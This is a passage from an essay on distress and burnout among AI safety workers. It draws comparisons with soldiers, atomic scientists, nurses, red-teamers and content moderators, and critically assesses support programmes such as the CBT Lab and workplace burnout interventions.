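*Mental Time Travel in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the soldiers had "flashforwards" to what might happen and reacted to them as strongly as to past events. Soldiers who reacted more strongly before deployment also tended to have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress during and after it. *Predictors of pretraumatic stress during the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* puts the sample at 610 and reports that the soldiers with stronger reactions also scored higher on neuroticism and depression. Temperament may therefore explain part of the link.

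The psychiatrist Lise Van Susteren applied the phrase "pre-traumatic stress disorder" to climate scientists who are preoccupied with their findings and feel powerless to make anyone respond, according to The Wheeler Centre's *Why can't scientists cry*. It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and the evidence for it is much weaker in scientists than in soldiers. Calabria and Marks describe no study that measured it in climate scientists. *Coming to terms with climate change*, a glossary of the field, notes that most discussion of it has been in the humanities and social sciences and may treat ordinary distress as an illness.

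*Climate Change Related Depression, Anxiety and Stress Symptoms Perceived by Medical Students* found that many students worried about climate change, but none scored high enough to suggest climate-related trauma symptoms. The students lived far from any climate disaster and didn't study climate change for a living, so climate scientists could still be different.

The term "pre-traumatic stress" describes some experiences in AI safety well. A mother who can't stop picturing her son's death has something like a soldier's flashforward. But soldiers know roughly when they will deploy and come home. Nobody has studied what happens to people who spend twenty years expecting a trauma that may never come.

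### Atomic scientists and responsibility for what one built

The scientists who built the atomic bomb are the closest precedent for staff at frontier AI companies. Many joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project, but most of his colleagues stayed. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city, but the government didn't take this advice.

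In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), Richard Feynman recalls sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the war and working out how far the destruction would reach if an atomic bomb fell nearby. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy, because it would all be destroyed soon. Forty years later he was glad they had ignored such reasoning. He resembles Alex, the engineer in Ivanov's cases who wondered whether to floss his teeth, and his story is a good argument for continuing with long-term projects. It can't show that he was wrong about the risk in 1945, because he would probably not have been able to write such a memoir if a nuclear war had followed.

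Other scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in late 1945, and lobbied Congress to move atomic energy from military to civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put it under a civilian commission. They also campaigned for international control of atomic energy but failed to achieve it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

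The atomic scientists' success suggests that people who built a dangerous technology can have unusual authority when they argue for limits on it. The 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who signed the July 2026 letter relied on similar authority. We don't know whether organising eased anyone's guilt, because nobody surveyed the atomic scientists' mental health at the time.

AI company staff are in some ways in a harder position than the atomic scientists were. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb could do, but AI researchers have to persuade people of a danger that many experts doubt. The atomic scientists had also finished their main task, and many went back to universities, while an AI researcher who signs a letter may have to test a stronger model a few days later. But AI researchers who resign can join a rival company or a non-profit, while wartime physicists had fewer places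 to go.

### Clinicians and understaffing

Doctors and nurses often know what a patient needs but lack the time to provide it. Wendy Dean, Simon Talbot and Austin Dean argued in *Reframing Clinician Distress* (2019) that "burnout" is the wrong name for the resulting distress, because it suggests that the clinician wasn't tough enough. They preferred "moral injury", which puts the blame on the system. Calabria and Marks cite a study of healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic in which those with high levels of moral injury had more anxiety, depression, alcohol misuse and post-traumatic stress.

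Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 nurses in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals for *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002). They found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 23% higher odds of burnout. At that rate, if 30% of nurses with four patients each were burned out, about 50% of nurses with eight would be. Badly run hospitals may have other problems besides too few nurses, so hiring alone might not reduce burnout by that much.

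Ruth has a similar problem, with three weeks to test a model and nobody to check her work. Sending her on a resilience course would not add another evaluator. Her company can probably afford to hire one more easily than a public hospital can afford another nurse.

Nurses have clearer standards for good work than AI safety evaluators do. A nurse who misses a patient's dose of medicine knows she has fallen short, and her colleagues would agree. Evaluators have no settled standard for how much testing is enough to consider a model safe, so an evaluator may feel she has failed however many people her company hires. She also doesn't see her work help someone, as a nurse does when a patient recovers.

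### Advocates, aid workers and their colleagues

Animal advocates, like many AI safety workers, care about a vast harm that most people ignore. Advocates who take a weekend off know that the slaughter will continue, which makes rest hard to justify. *"Nobody's Paying Me to Cry"* (Paul Gorski and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 American animal rights activists who had burned out. They attributed their burnout to conflict and mistreatment within their movement, as well as the strain of caring about suffering animals.

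Gorski's team chose interviewees who had burned out, so the interviews can suggest causes of burnout but can't show how common each one is. Conflict with allies plausibly hurts more than hostility from opponents, because an activist expects the meat industry to oppose her and other activists to support her. If those activists turn on her, she may lose her friends and her reason for putting up with everything else.

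AI safety has the same weakness, since people in the field argue over whether anyone should work at a frontier company, and those who disagree may share a house or a funder. But animal advocates are responding to suffering that is happening now, whereas AI catastrophe is a prediction, and many AI safety jobs pay far better than animal advocacy. Low pay may therefore push out some animal advocates who would have stayed in a better-funded movement.

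Research on aid workers shows how to find out whether a job causes distress. In a study published in 2012, Barbara Lopes Cardozo and colleagues tested international aid workers before they left, when they returned and several months later. About 10% had symptoms of depression before deployment, and about 20% had them at both later tests. Because the team had tested workers before deployment, they could rule out the possibility that all the depressed workers already had symptoms when they started. An AI safety fellowship could get the same baseline by surveying people before their first day.

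### Red-teamers and content moderators

Red-teamers try to provoke an AI model into producing harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness. A red-teamer might pose as a white supremacist or an abuser, coax the model into helping, record how harmful the result is, and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this work could be harder on people than content moderation, because moderators review disturbing material whereas red-teamers help to create it.

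In research on American veterans, those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than others with similar exposure to violence. In an experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. In interviews, red-teamers described intrusive thoughts and poor sleep, and felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. But red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, so this distress isn't inevitable.

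Pendse and colleagues looked to other professions for ways to help red-teamers. Actors who play violent characters "de-role" afterwards, using small rituals to separate themselves from the character. A red-teamer could do something similar by keeping a separate computer account for attacks. Managers could vary red-teamers' assignments, as some therapists' employers do. Conflict photographers limit their exposure to disturbing images, as they would with radiation. The suggestions are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them on red-teamers.

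In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans from regional universities, which many employers look down on, to make chatbots insult people like them. In about 45 minutes, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Their distress rose sharply from before the session to after it, and they came to think that others valued their group less. Their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly, and interviews suggested that many felt empowered by protecting others. Fourteen wanted more time, but five had reactions that worried the researchers.

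The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have arisen because the task was tiring. It also measured only the immediate effect, and the team had screened out seven applicants who seemed especially vulnerable. Red-teamers who do this work for months, at a company that didn't screen them, could fare worse.

Content moderators provide better evidence about long exposure. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and found that 26% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder and 48% above the threshold for depression. Daily hours spent on distressing material didn't help predict either condition. Moderators who thought their workplace took wellbeing seriously were less depressed, although depression may also make people judge their employer more harshly.

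High depression scores were also common among better-paid moderators. Most of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while more than half of a group of 19 American moderators earned at least $90,000. Of the Americans, 42% scored above the threshold for depression, compared with 48% of the international moderators, a difference too small to be reliable with so few Americans.

The American results also depended heavily on how disorders were measured. Five of the 19 appeared to have post-traumatic stress disorder based on a questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers also found that moderators were about eight times as likely as data labellers and technology support staff to have a current mood disorder, though with groups of this size that could mean six people against one. A survey of AI safety workers that relied on questionnaires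 could similarly exaggerate how many have a disorder. Greenberg also used questionnaires, so this tendency to exaggerate makes his low rates more reassuring.

Much of this applies to AI evaluators who test models for violent or sexual content. An alignment researcher who reads code all day isn't exposed to such material but may also have to keep her work secret. Moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more symptoms, perhaps because they had less support or because people who feel ill talk less. Volunteers and temporary workers have the least protection. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that volunteers get only the help that organisers choose to offer. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, often get little or no warning of what they will see.

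### Does distress stop people working or move them to act?

Distress seems both to motivate people and to harm their wellbeing, depending on the emotion and on whether they can do anything about its cause. *From Anger to Action* (Stanley et al., 2021) surveyed Australians about climate change. Those who felt angry about it were more likely to take part in activism and had better mental health, while those who felt anxious or depressed about it had lower wellbeing. Activism may also make people angry, because they learn more about who is blocking change.

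The evidence on how climate concern affects scientists' work is mixed. About 31% of the Chilean researchers said concern about climate change at least sometimes interfered with their work or study, but fewer than 4% said it did almost always or always. In *Nature*'s poll, 66% of IPCC authors said they engaged in climate advocacy. The poll doesn't show whether distress motivated them, or whether distressed authors did more advocacy.

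Feeling powerless may do more damage than fear. Steentjes and Roberts cite an American report in which burned-out climate professionals named their inability to solve the crisis as a main reason. This supports Woods's view that people in AI safety burn out because they don't expect to succeed, although people aren't always right about why they burned out. Taking action doesn't guarantee relief. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* reports that people in New Zealand who were more concerned about climate change became more distressed over the following year, and some of them were presumably taking action.

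People in distress can also keep doing good work for a while. Kim's participants broke the chatbots' rules in most of their attempts while their distress was rising, and the red-teamers whom Pendse and colleagues describe felt worse as they became more skilled. A manager who judges Ruth's health by her results could therefore miss her distress until she stops producing them.

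## What support exists, and does it work?

AI safety researchers whose managers miss their distress may have to look for help themselves. As of late 2026, they can choose a therapist or coach from a directory, join a peer group, or use whatever support their employer pays for. Nobody has published a randomised trial of any of these with AI safety workers, so the best evidence on what works comes from studies in hospitals and offices.

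### What is running in late 2026

The oldest service began in October 2019, after 30% of the 303 respondents to the 2018 survey of effective altruists said they could benefit from help finding care. According to Mental Health Navigator (2025), volunteers met people one to one and looked for care that suited their needs, location and insurance. This advisory service closed in early 2024. Most of its volunteers had moved to new jobs, and recruiting and training each replacement would have cost £400 to £500.

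The list of providers survived, and Julia Wise now runs it on a separate site for effective altruists, with one table of mental health providers and another of coaches. The original site has become a general guide to free or cheap help. In 2026 a coach in the community counted 80 therapists and coaches on the list, nearly all of whom offered a free first session. A coach can help someone plan her week or prepare for a hard conversation with her manager, but doesn't need a licence and shouldn't treat depression.

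Several fellowships employ people to look after participants. MATS's September job advert, *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026), describes someone who meets fellows one to one, offers emotional support, spots problems early and refers people elsewhere. Applicants need two to five years' experience in some mix of community building, management, counselling, coaching and mentoring, so the person hired may have no clinical training. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, has also advertised for a community health lead. One writer on LessWrong welcomed such roles but thought the people in them usually had too little time to do more than react to crises.

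The largest programme made for this community is probably the CBT Lab, which runs online groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Rethink Wellbeing (2026), the charity behind it, took applications for its winter groups until 5 October. Its operations lead expected the groups to start in early or mid-November and said people in AI safety would be among its highest priorities.

Employers vary in the support they provide. 80,000 Hours paid the full cost of its employees' places in the programme, according to Rethink Wellbeing's *Applications Open* (2024). The writer who estimated AI safety's lost output had the impression that many organisations in the field offer good mental health benefits, but wasn't sure.

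Informal groups are harder to track. The charity Rethink Wellbeing reported in *Boost your Mental Resilience to Grow your Impact* that three of its five pilot groups had decided to keep meeting. A forum reader who had worked in a different safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people responsible for similar hazards at different companies compared technical problems. Nobody intended these meetings as emotional support, but the reader felt less alone with a difficult problem after attending them. Evaluators at rival AI companies could hold similar meetings, within the limits of what they may disclose, without anyone having to admit to needing help.

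### Twelve weeks in a peer-guided group

Suppose Nadia, the researcher living from grant to grant, joins the CBT Lab. Rethink Wellbeing places her in a group with four to six other people. They meet online with a trained volunteer for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, and again in week 12. Including reading and practice, she spends four to five hours a week on the programme. A clinical psychologist supervises the programme. A grant covers the cost, but Nadia pays a deposit of $200, or less than $50 if she can't afford that. She gets it back if she attends eight of the nine sessions and completes the surveys.

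In *Pre-reed week 1*, a chapter from what appears to be the programme's 2025 workbook, participants start by choosing one or two easy changes to their sleep, exercise, diet or social life. They leave habits meant to raise productivity for later. Nadia decides to charge her phone in the kitchen five nights a week rather than every night, because a plan that allows for lapses is easier to keep.

Participants next learn to notice unhelpful automatic thoughts, look for more balanced versions and postpone worrying to a set time, as *Pre-reed week 2* explains. If Nadia thinks at dinner that her last rejection proves she has no talent, she writes the thought down and returns to it at seven the next evening.

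This is harder with thoughts that may be true. *Pre-read week 3* gives participants a flowchart for deciding what to do with them. If Nadia can do something about the problem, she plans a first step and puts it in her calendar. If she can't, she practises accepting that this is how things are for now and asks how she can still live well. If the thought keeps returning, she tries "defusion", which means letting a thought be present without becoming absorbed in it. In one of the workbook's examples, a participant does this by singing "I'm unlikeable" in a silly voice. These methods suit fear of an AI catastrophe because people can use them without disputing the forecast.

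By week 7 the group is practising exposure. *Pre-read week 7-8, 12* has participants list about 7 to 12 things they avoid and rate how distressing each would be from 0 to 100. Nadia avoids showing people unfinished work. She rates sending one paragraph to a friend at 25, sharing a draft with her group at 50 and posting it publicly at 85. Before sharing the draft, she writes down a 60% chance that readers will decide she doesn't belong in the field. Two people reply with corrections, and one asks to see the next version. She records this and lowers her estimate to 40%. The next day she repeats the exercise with another draft.

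In week 8 participants work on a practical problem, such as an unsuitable job, and then practise on their own until the last meeting. The workbook advises anyone with an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder to see a professional before trying exposure by themselves. This advice matters for a researcher with scrupulosity, who could easily turn the weekly logs into another ritual.

### Does it add eight hours a week?

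The claim that the programme adds four to eight productive hours a week comes from the charity itself, Rethink Wellbeing, whose operations lead gave that range on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. The published figures are mostly at the upper end of that range or above it. Rethink Wellbeing reported about nine hours for its 2023 groups and about eight for 2025, of which about six were "impactful". A pitch to universities, *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*, gives six to eight.

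These are not all extra hours at a desk. A footnote in Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains the calculation for 2024. Participants worked 2.7 more hours a week on average by week 12. They also judged themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the charity converted into another 5.2 hours:

weekly gain = 2.7 + 5.2 = 7.9 hours

Both numbers come from participants' self-reports, and about two thirds of the total depends on how productive they felt. People who have just spent 12 weeks trying to improve may feel more productive partly because they hope the effort was worthwhile.

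The average also covers only 48 of the 59 people who started in 2024, because eight dropped out and three didn't complete the questionnaire in week 12. If those 11 gained nothing, the average for everyone who started falls to 6.4 hours. In 2023, three of 42 dropped out.

The more serious problem is that the charity compared people only with their earlier selves. People tend to join such a programme when they feel worse than usual, and many would have felt better three months later without it. A simple formula predicts how much:

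expected later score = usual average + r × (first score − usual average)

Here r is the correlation between people's scores on the two dates. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, people like these might usually average 6 but join when they average 9. If r is 0.6, they should average 7.8 after 12 weeks without help.

That would account for about half of the improvement the programme's participants reported, though the true share could be larger or smaller because the usual average and the correlation in the example are guesses. *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) followed 218 people over three years. Some of the study's researchers work for the charity. Average depression scores started between 8.6 and 9.9 and fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points. Anxiety scores also fell each year, but only the 2025 drop was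 statistically significant.

In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing planned to run a randomised trial in 2024. *Global controlled trial on effects of an online self help program*, the trial it registered, instead compared versions of the programme, and participants chose which one to join. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in outcomes between the standard groups, a cheaper version with less guidance and one based on another kind of therapy. Attendance was 81% in the standard groups and 51% in the cheaper version. The reported statistics imply that only about 95 of the 137 participants supplied scores in week 12, too few to show that the versions work equally well. Rethink Wellbeing calls this a controlled trial but says that it had no untreated group and doesn't establish cause.

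The programme is still reasonable to offer because even a small benefit would justify its full price, which was $550 in 2024. If it adds three hours a week for only 12 weeks, those hours are worth about $830 at the American median wage the charity uses. The charity's own estimate of $8,900 to $12,100 assumes that the eight-hour gain lasts a full year, much longer than the charity followed participants.

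Some effective altruists disliked the emphasis on productivity from the start. In 2023 a reader worried that it would reinforce the belief that people's wellbeing matters only because it helps them work, a belief that makes many of them unwell. The charity's programme manager largely agreed, but said that people who feel they don't deserve care may accept it for the sake of others. Another reader pointed out that donors need some reason to spend charitable money on members of their own movement rather than on people in greater need. The manager said that the sessions themselves wouldn't stress productivity. Participants who dread work less but don't gain any working hours have still got what most people want from therapy.

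### What trials in other workplaces have found

Researchers have tested many ways of reducing burnout. Individual measures, such as mindfulness courses or coaching, are meant to change how a person copes. Organisational measures change the job, for example by shortening shifts or giving staff more say over their tasks.

*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Maria Panagioti and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 controlled studies of about 1,550 doctors and provides the clearest comparison of organisational and individual measures. Organisational measures lowered burnout by 0.45 standard deviations and individual ones by 0.18. If 30% of staff at a workplace scored above some threshold for exhaustion, and scores followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.45 would cut that share to about 17% and a drop of 0.18 to about 24%.

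Later evidence is less clear. *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* found that organisational measures lowered emotional exhaustion in doctors in training by 0.22 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a drop of 0.47 to a rise of 0.04. The estimate is therefore compatible with both Panagioti's result and no effect. Changes to working hours alone did no better.

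In *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, Aust and colleagues (2023) examined existing reviews covering many occupations. They judged that there was strong evidence that organisational measures can reduce burnout, though the reductions were small. Two of the reviews compared organisational measures with individual ones and reached opposite conclusions. In another, combining the two worked better, and for longer, than organisational measures alone.

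Researchers have studied individual measures much more often than organisational ones, partly because it is easier to randomly assign people to a course than whole departments to a new rota. For *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout*, Bes, Shoman and colleagues (2023) searched for controlled trials of organisational measures against exhaustion and narrowed 2,425 records to 11 articles. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* reports that individual measures were often followed by improvement and calls the evidence on organisational ones "limited and inconsistent". Many of the studies it covers had a substantial risk of bias, so this difference may reflect how much each approach has been studied more than how well it works.

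The available evidence suggests that neither approach does much to reduce cynicism. *Subtypes in clinical burnout patients enrolled in an employee rehabilitation program* cites a meta-analysis in which burnout programmes had small effects on overall burnout (0.22) and exhaustion (0.17), but none on cynicism or reduced effectiveness. An evaluator who is cynical because she thinks her company ignores her reports would probably need to see it act on one before she became less cynical.

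In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), William Fleming examined wellbeing programmes at ordinary employers, using survey answers from 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations. Workers who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness, coaching or similar schemes were no better off than colleagues who hadn't. The exception was volunteering, which was associated with slightly higher wellbeing.

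Fleming's result doesn't prove that the schemes failed, because workers who already felt worse may have been more likely to sign up. In that case, a programme that brought them up to their colleagues' level would appear to have had no effect. The CBT Lab's before-and-after figures have the opposite weakness, because they include natural recovery, which makes the programme look more effective than it is. A wellbeing course therefore probably helps less than its provider's own results suggest, but it may still help.

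### What an employer should try first

It is unclear from the average effects whether an employer should start by changing the job or by supporting the individual. Changing the job has the practical advantages of reaching people who would never ask for help and removing some of the strain instead of teaching staff to bear it. It can also lower job demands and increase job resources at the same time.

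Setting clear expectations takes less effort than other kinds of support. Before Ruth starts testing a model, her company can write down which results would delay the release, how much testing is enough and who makes the decision. This takes a few meetings, and she will know when she has done her job.

Giving researchers more control can also cost little. The company could let Ruth set a date after which any change engineers make to the model she is testing extends her deadline. *An urgent call to address work-related psychosocial hazards and improve worker well-being*, which summarises Aust's findings, rates the evidence as moderate for giving workers influence over their tasks and strong for changing working time.

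Workload is harder to reduce, because the company has to drop some tests, allow more time or hire someone. It should start by asking evaluators which tests have never affected a decision. If they can't name any, the company needs more people or a later deadline.

Leave helps only if someone else does the work. Suppose that a company releases a model every two months and gives each evaluator a week off afterwards. Each person then misses six of about 46 working weeks a year, or 13%, so a team of eight needs one more evaluator to do the same amount of testing. The extra evaluator would cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, while twenty therapy sessions for each of the eight, at $150 a session, would cost $24,000. A manager with a limited budget might buy only the therapy, but Ruth would then have to fit the sessions around the same 14-hour days.

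The extra evaluator also makes it possible to protect Ruth's leave. She hands over her open questions on her last day before it, her colleague answers messages about the release, and nobody holds it against her that she was unreachable. Without a handover, she returns to a week of unanswered questions and learns not to take time off.

Employers should still pay for treatment, which some staff will need whatever their workload. Staff could also agree on limits with their managers before a busy period. One person hoping to enter the field suggested that new employees write down their likely causes of burnout and how they plan to prevent it, then share this with their team, so that nobody is surprised when they stop work at six.

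*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes regular therapy or resilience sessions in fellowship programmes, support inside organisations, and free services for everyone in the field. Its writer thought all of this might cost about $300,000. That seems too low if the sessions are with individual therapists. Divided among the roughly 2,250 fellowship places forecast for 2026, it comes to $133 each, or about one session. The same money would buy about 545 places in peer groups at the CBT Lab's 2024 price.

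### Why help goes unused

Providers say they have room for more clients. In nearly five years of coaching, the coach who counted 80 providers had received only about a dozen inquiries from effective altruists outside conferences and taken on fewer than half of them. The coach admitted to not advertising much. Yet more than 350 people applied to the CBT Lab in 2023, when it had room for 55. People want some kinds of help, and they seem more willing to apply for a cheap group with a fixed start date than to choose a provider they don't know from a list of 80.

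Many people never hear about the available support. The CBT Lab's operations lead said its main bottleneck was now reaching people, because it advertises on forums, in Slack channels and through organisations where it already knows someone. A government evaluator who doesn't use those channels won't see the notice. Others find the directory but still don't find a therapist. The writer who estimated the field's lost output searched for one and didn't find the existing lists very helpful.

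The cost of support matters most to people without an employer. Rethink Wellbeing estimates that therapy or coaching typically costs $100 to $200 an hour. At $150 each, weekly sessions would take $1,800 of Nadia's grant over three months. Stigma is harder to assess because the people most ashamed of needing help may not have answered the 2021 survey's question about it.

People who work with secrets have another reason to avoid therapy. The LessWrong writer who asked for more psychological help mentioned that staff can't discuss confidential or hazardous research with an outside therapist. A reader asked whether any company forbids this or whether the problem was hypothetical. Either way, an employer can settle the question by stating in writing that staff may talk to a doctor or therapist about how their work affects them. Ruth can tell a therapist that she found a model doing something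 frightening and that her manager ignored it. She doesn't need to explain how the model did it.

Explaining AI safety to a therapist also takes time. The coach who compared it with climate science thinks a client may spend most of a session on this before getting to the anxiety. If Ruth needs two sessions, she uses up a third of a six-session scheme from her employer, but only a twelfth of a course of 24. She could shorten the explanation by sending the therapist two pages beforehand. The therapist needs to know what Ruth expects to happen, how sure she is and how it affects her life, but not how a neural network learns.

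### Insider or outsider?

A therapist who specialises in this community knows that a 25% estimate of the chance of human extinction is ordinary among her clients, and won't mistake it for a delusion or a symptom. She may also recognise patterns, such as guilt over unused energy, sooner than a general therapist would. Bella, whose therapist treated her fear as irrational, would probably have done better with a specialist.

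But the specialist may share the assumptions that are hurting the client. If she also believes that every hour counts, she may help Ruth tolerate a 70-hour week, whereas an outsider would ask why Ruth works one. She may have friends at Ruth's company, treat Ruth's manager or depend on the same people for referrals. These overlaps are hard to avoid in a field of a few thousand people, and Ruth may hold back if she expects to meet her therapist at a party.

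The case for specialists rests partly on research about tailoring. Rethink Wellbeing says that tailoring can increase engagement and effects up to fourfold, citing a 2006 review by Griner and Smith. That review covered adapting treatment to ethnic and cultural groups, often in the client's own language. A researcher at an AI company and a local therapist usually share a language and much of their culture already, so tailoring is likely to help less.

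The best choice depends on the problem. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder should put expertise in treating it first, even if the therapist has never heard of alignment. Someone deciding whether to resign may want a person with no stake in the answer. For dread about AI itself, a good compromise is a therapist who has treated several people from the field but doesn't work, socialise or look for funding in it. Ruth can learn a lot about a therapist in a free first session by saying what she believes about AI and seeing whether the therapist argues, agrees too eagerly or asks what it is like to live with that belief.

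### When colleagues double as counsellors

A reader of the LessWrong proposal noticed that it listed mental health support beside career coaching. The reader cited an article in the magazine *Asterisk* about the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that overlaps with AI safety. The article criticised people in that community for relying on the same circle for research and psychological support, which the reader thought was how cults form. A milder but more common danger is that a colleague who knows a researcher cries after work may give a demanding project to someone else, and the researcher may stop telling him the truth.

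In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, published the best-known account of what can go wrong. Her essay covered her experiences at and around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked organisation that taught reasoning skills. She described secrecy about research, even among colleagues, and serious talk of AI ending the world soon. She had a psychotic episode in late 2017 and went into a psychiatric hospital. She thought her surroundings had contributed to the episode.

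Readers disagreed sharply in the comments. Some recognised the atmosphere Taylor described. Others who knew the two organisations well said their own experience had been very different, and thought it unfair to compare the organisations with Leverage Research, a group that a former member had recently described in much harsher terms. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had left out the influence of a separate circle of friends. He later noted that the person at the centre of that circle disputed this.

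One person's history can't show what caused a psychotic episode, and no one has independently tested Taylor's explanation or Alexander's. Both describe a small group whose members relied on one another for ideas, friendship and judgements about what was reasonable. If someone in such a group begins to think strangely, there are few people to notice, and secrecy makes it harder to consult anyone else. A colleague who has hardly slept for days and becomes convinced of things that alarm her friends needs urgent medical care, and debating at length whether her ideas are correct could delay it.

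Fellowships can keep support separate from evaluation even with a small staff. The person Nadia talks to about her panic attacks shouldn't help decide whether she gets an extension, and she should know before their first conversation what that person will pass on and to whom. MATS expects its community managers to handle confidential information but also to coordinate with research managers about fellows' needs, so Nadia may want to ask where her information goes. No one from her peer group should later sit on a panel that might hire her.
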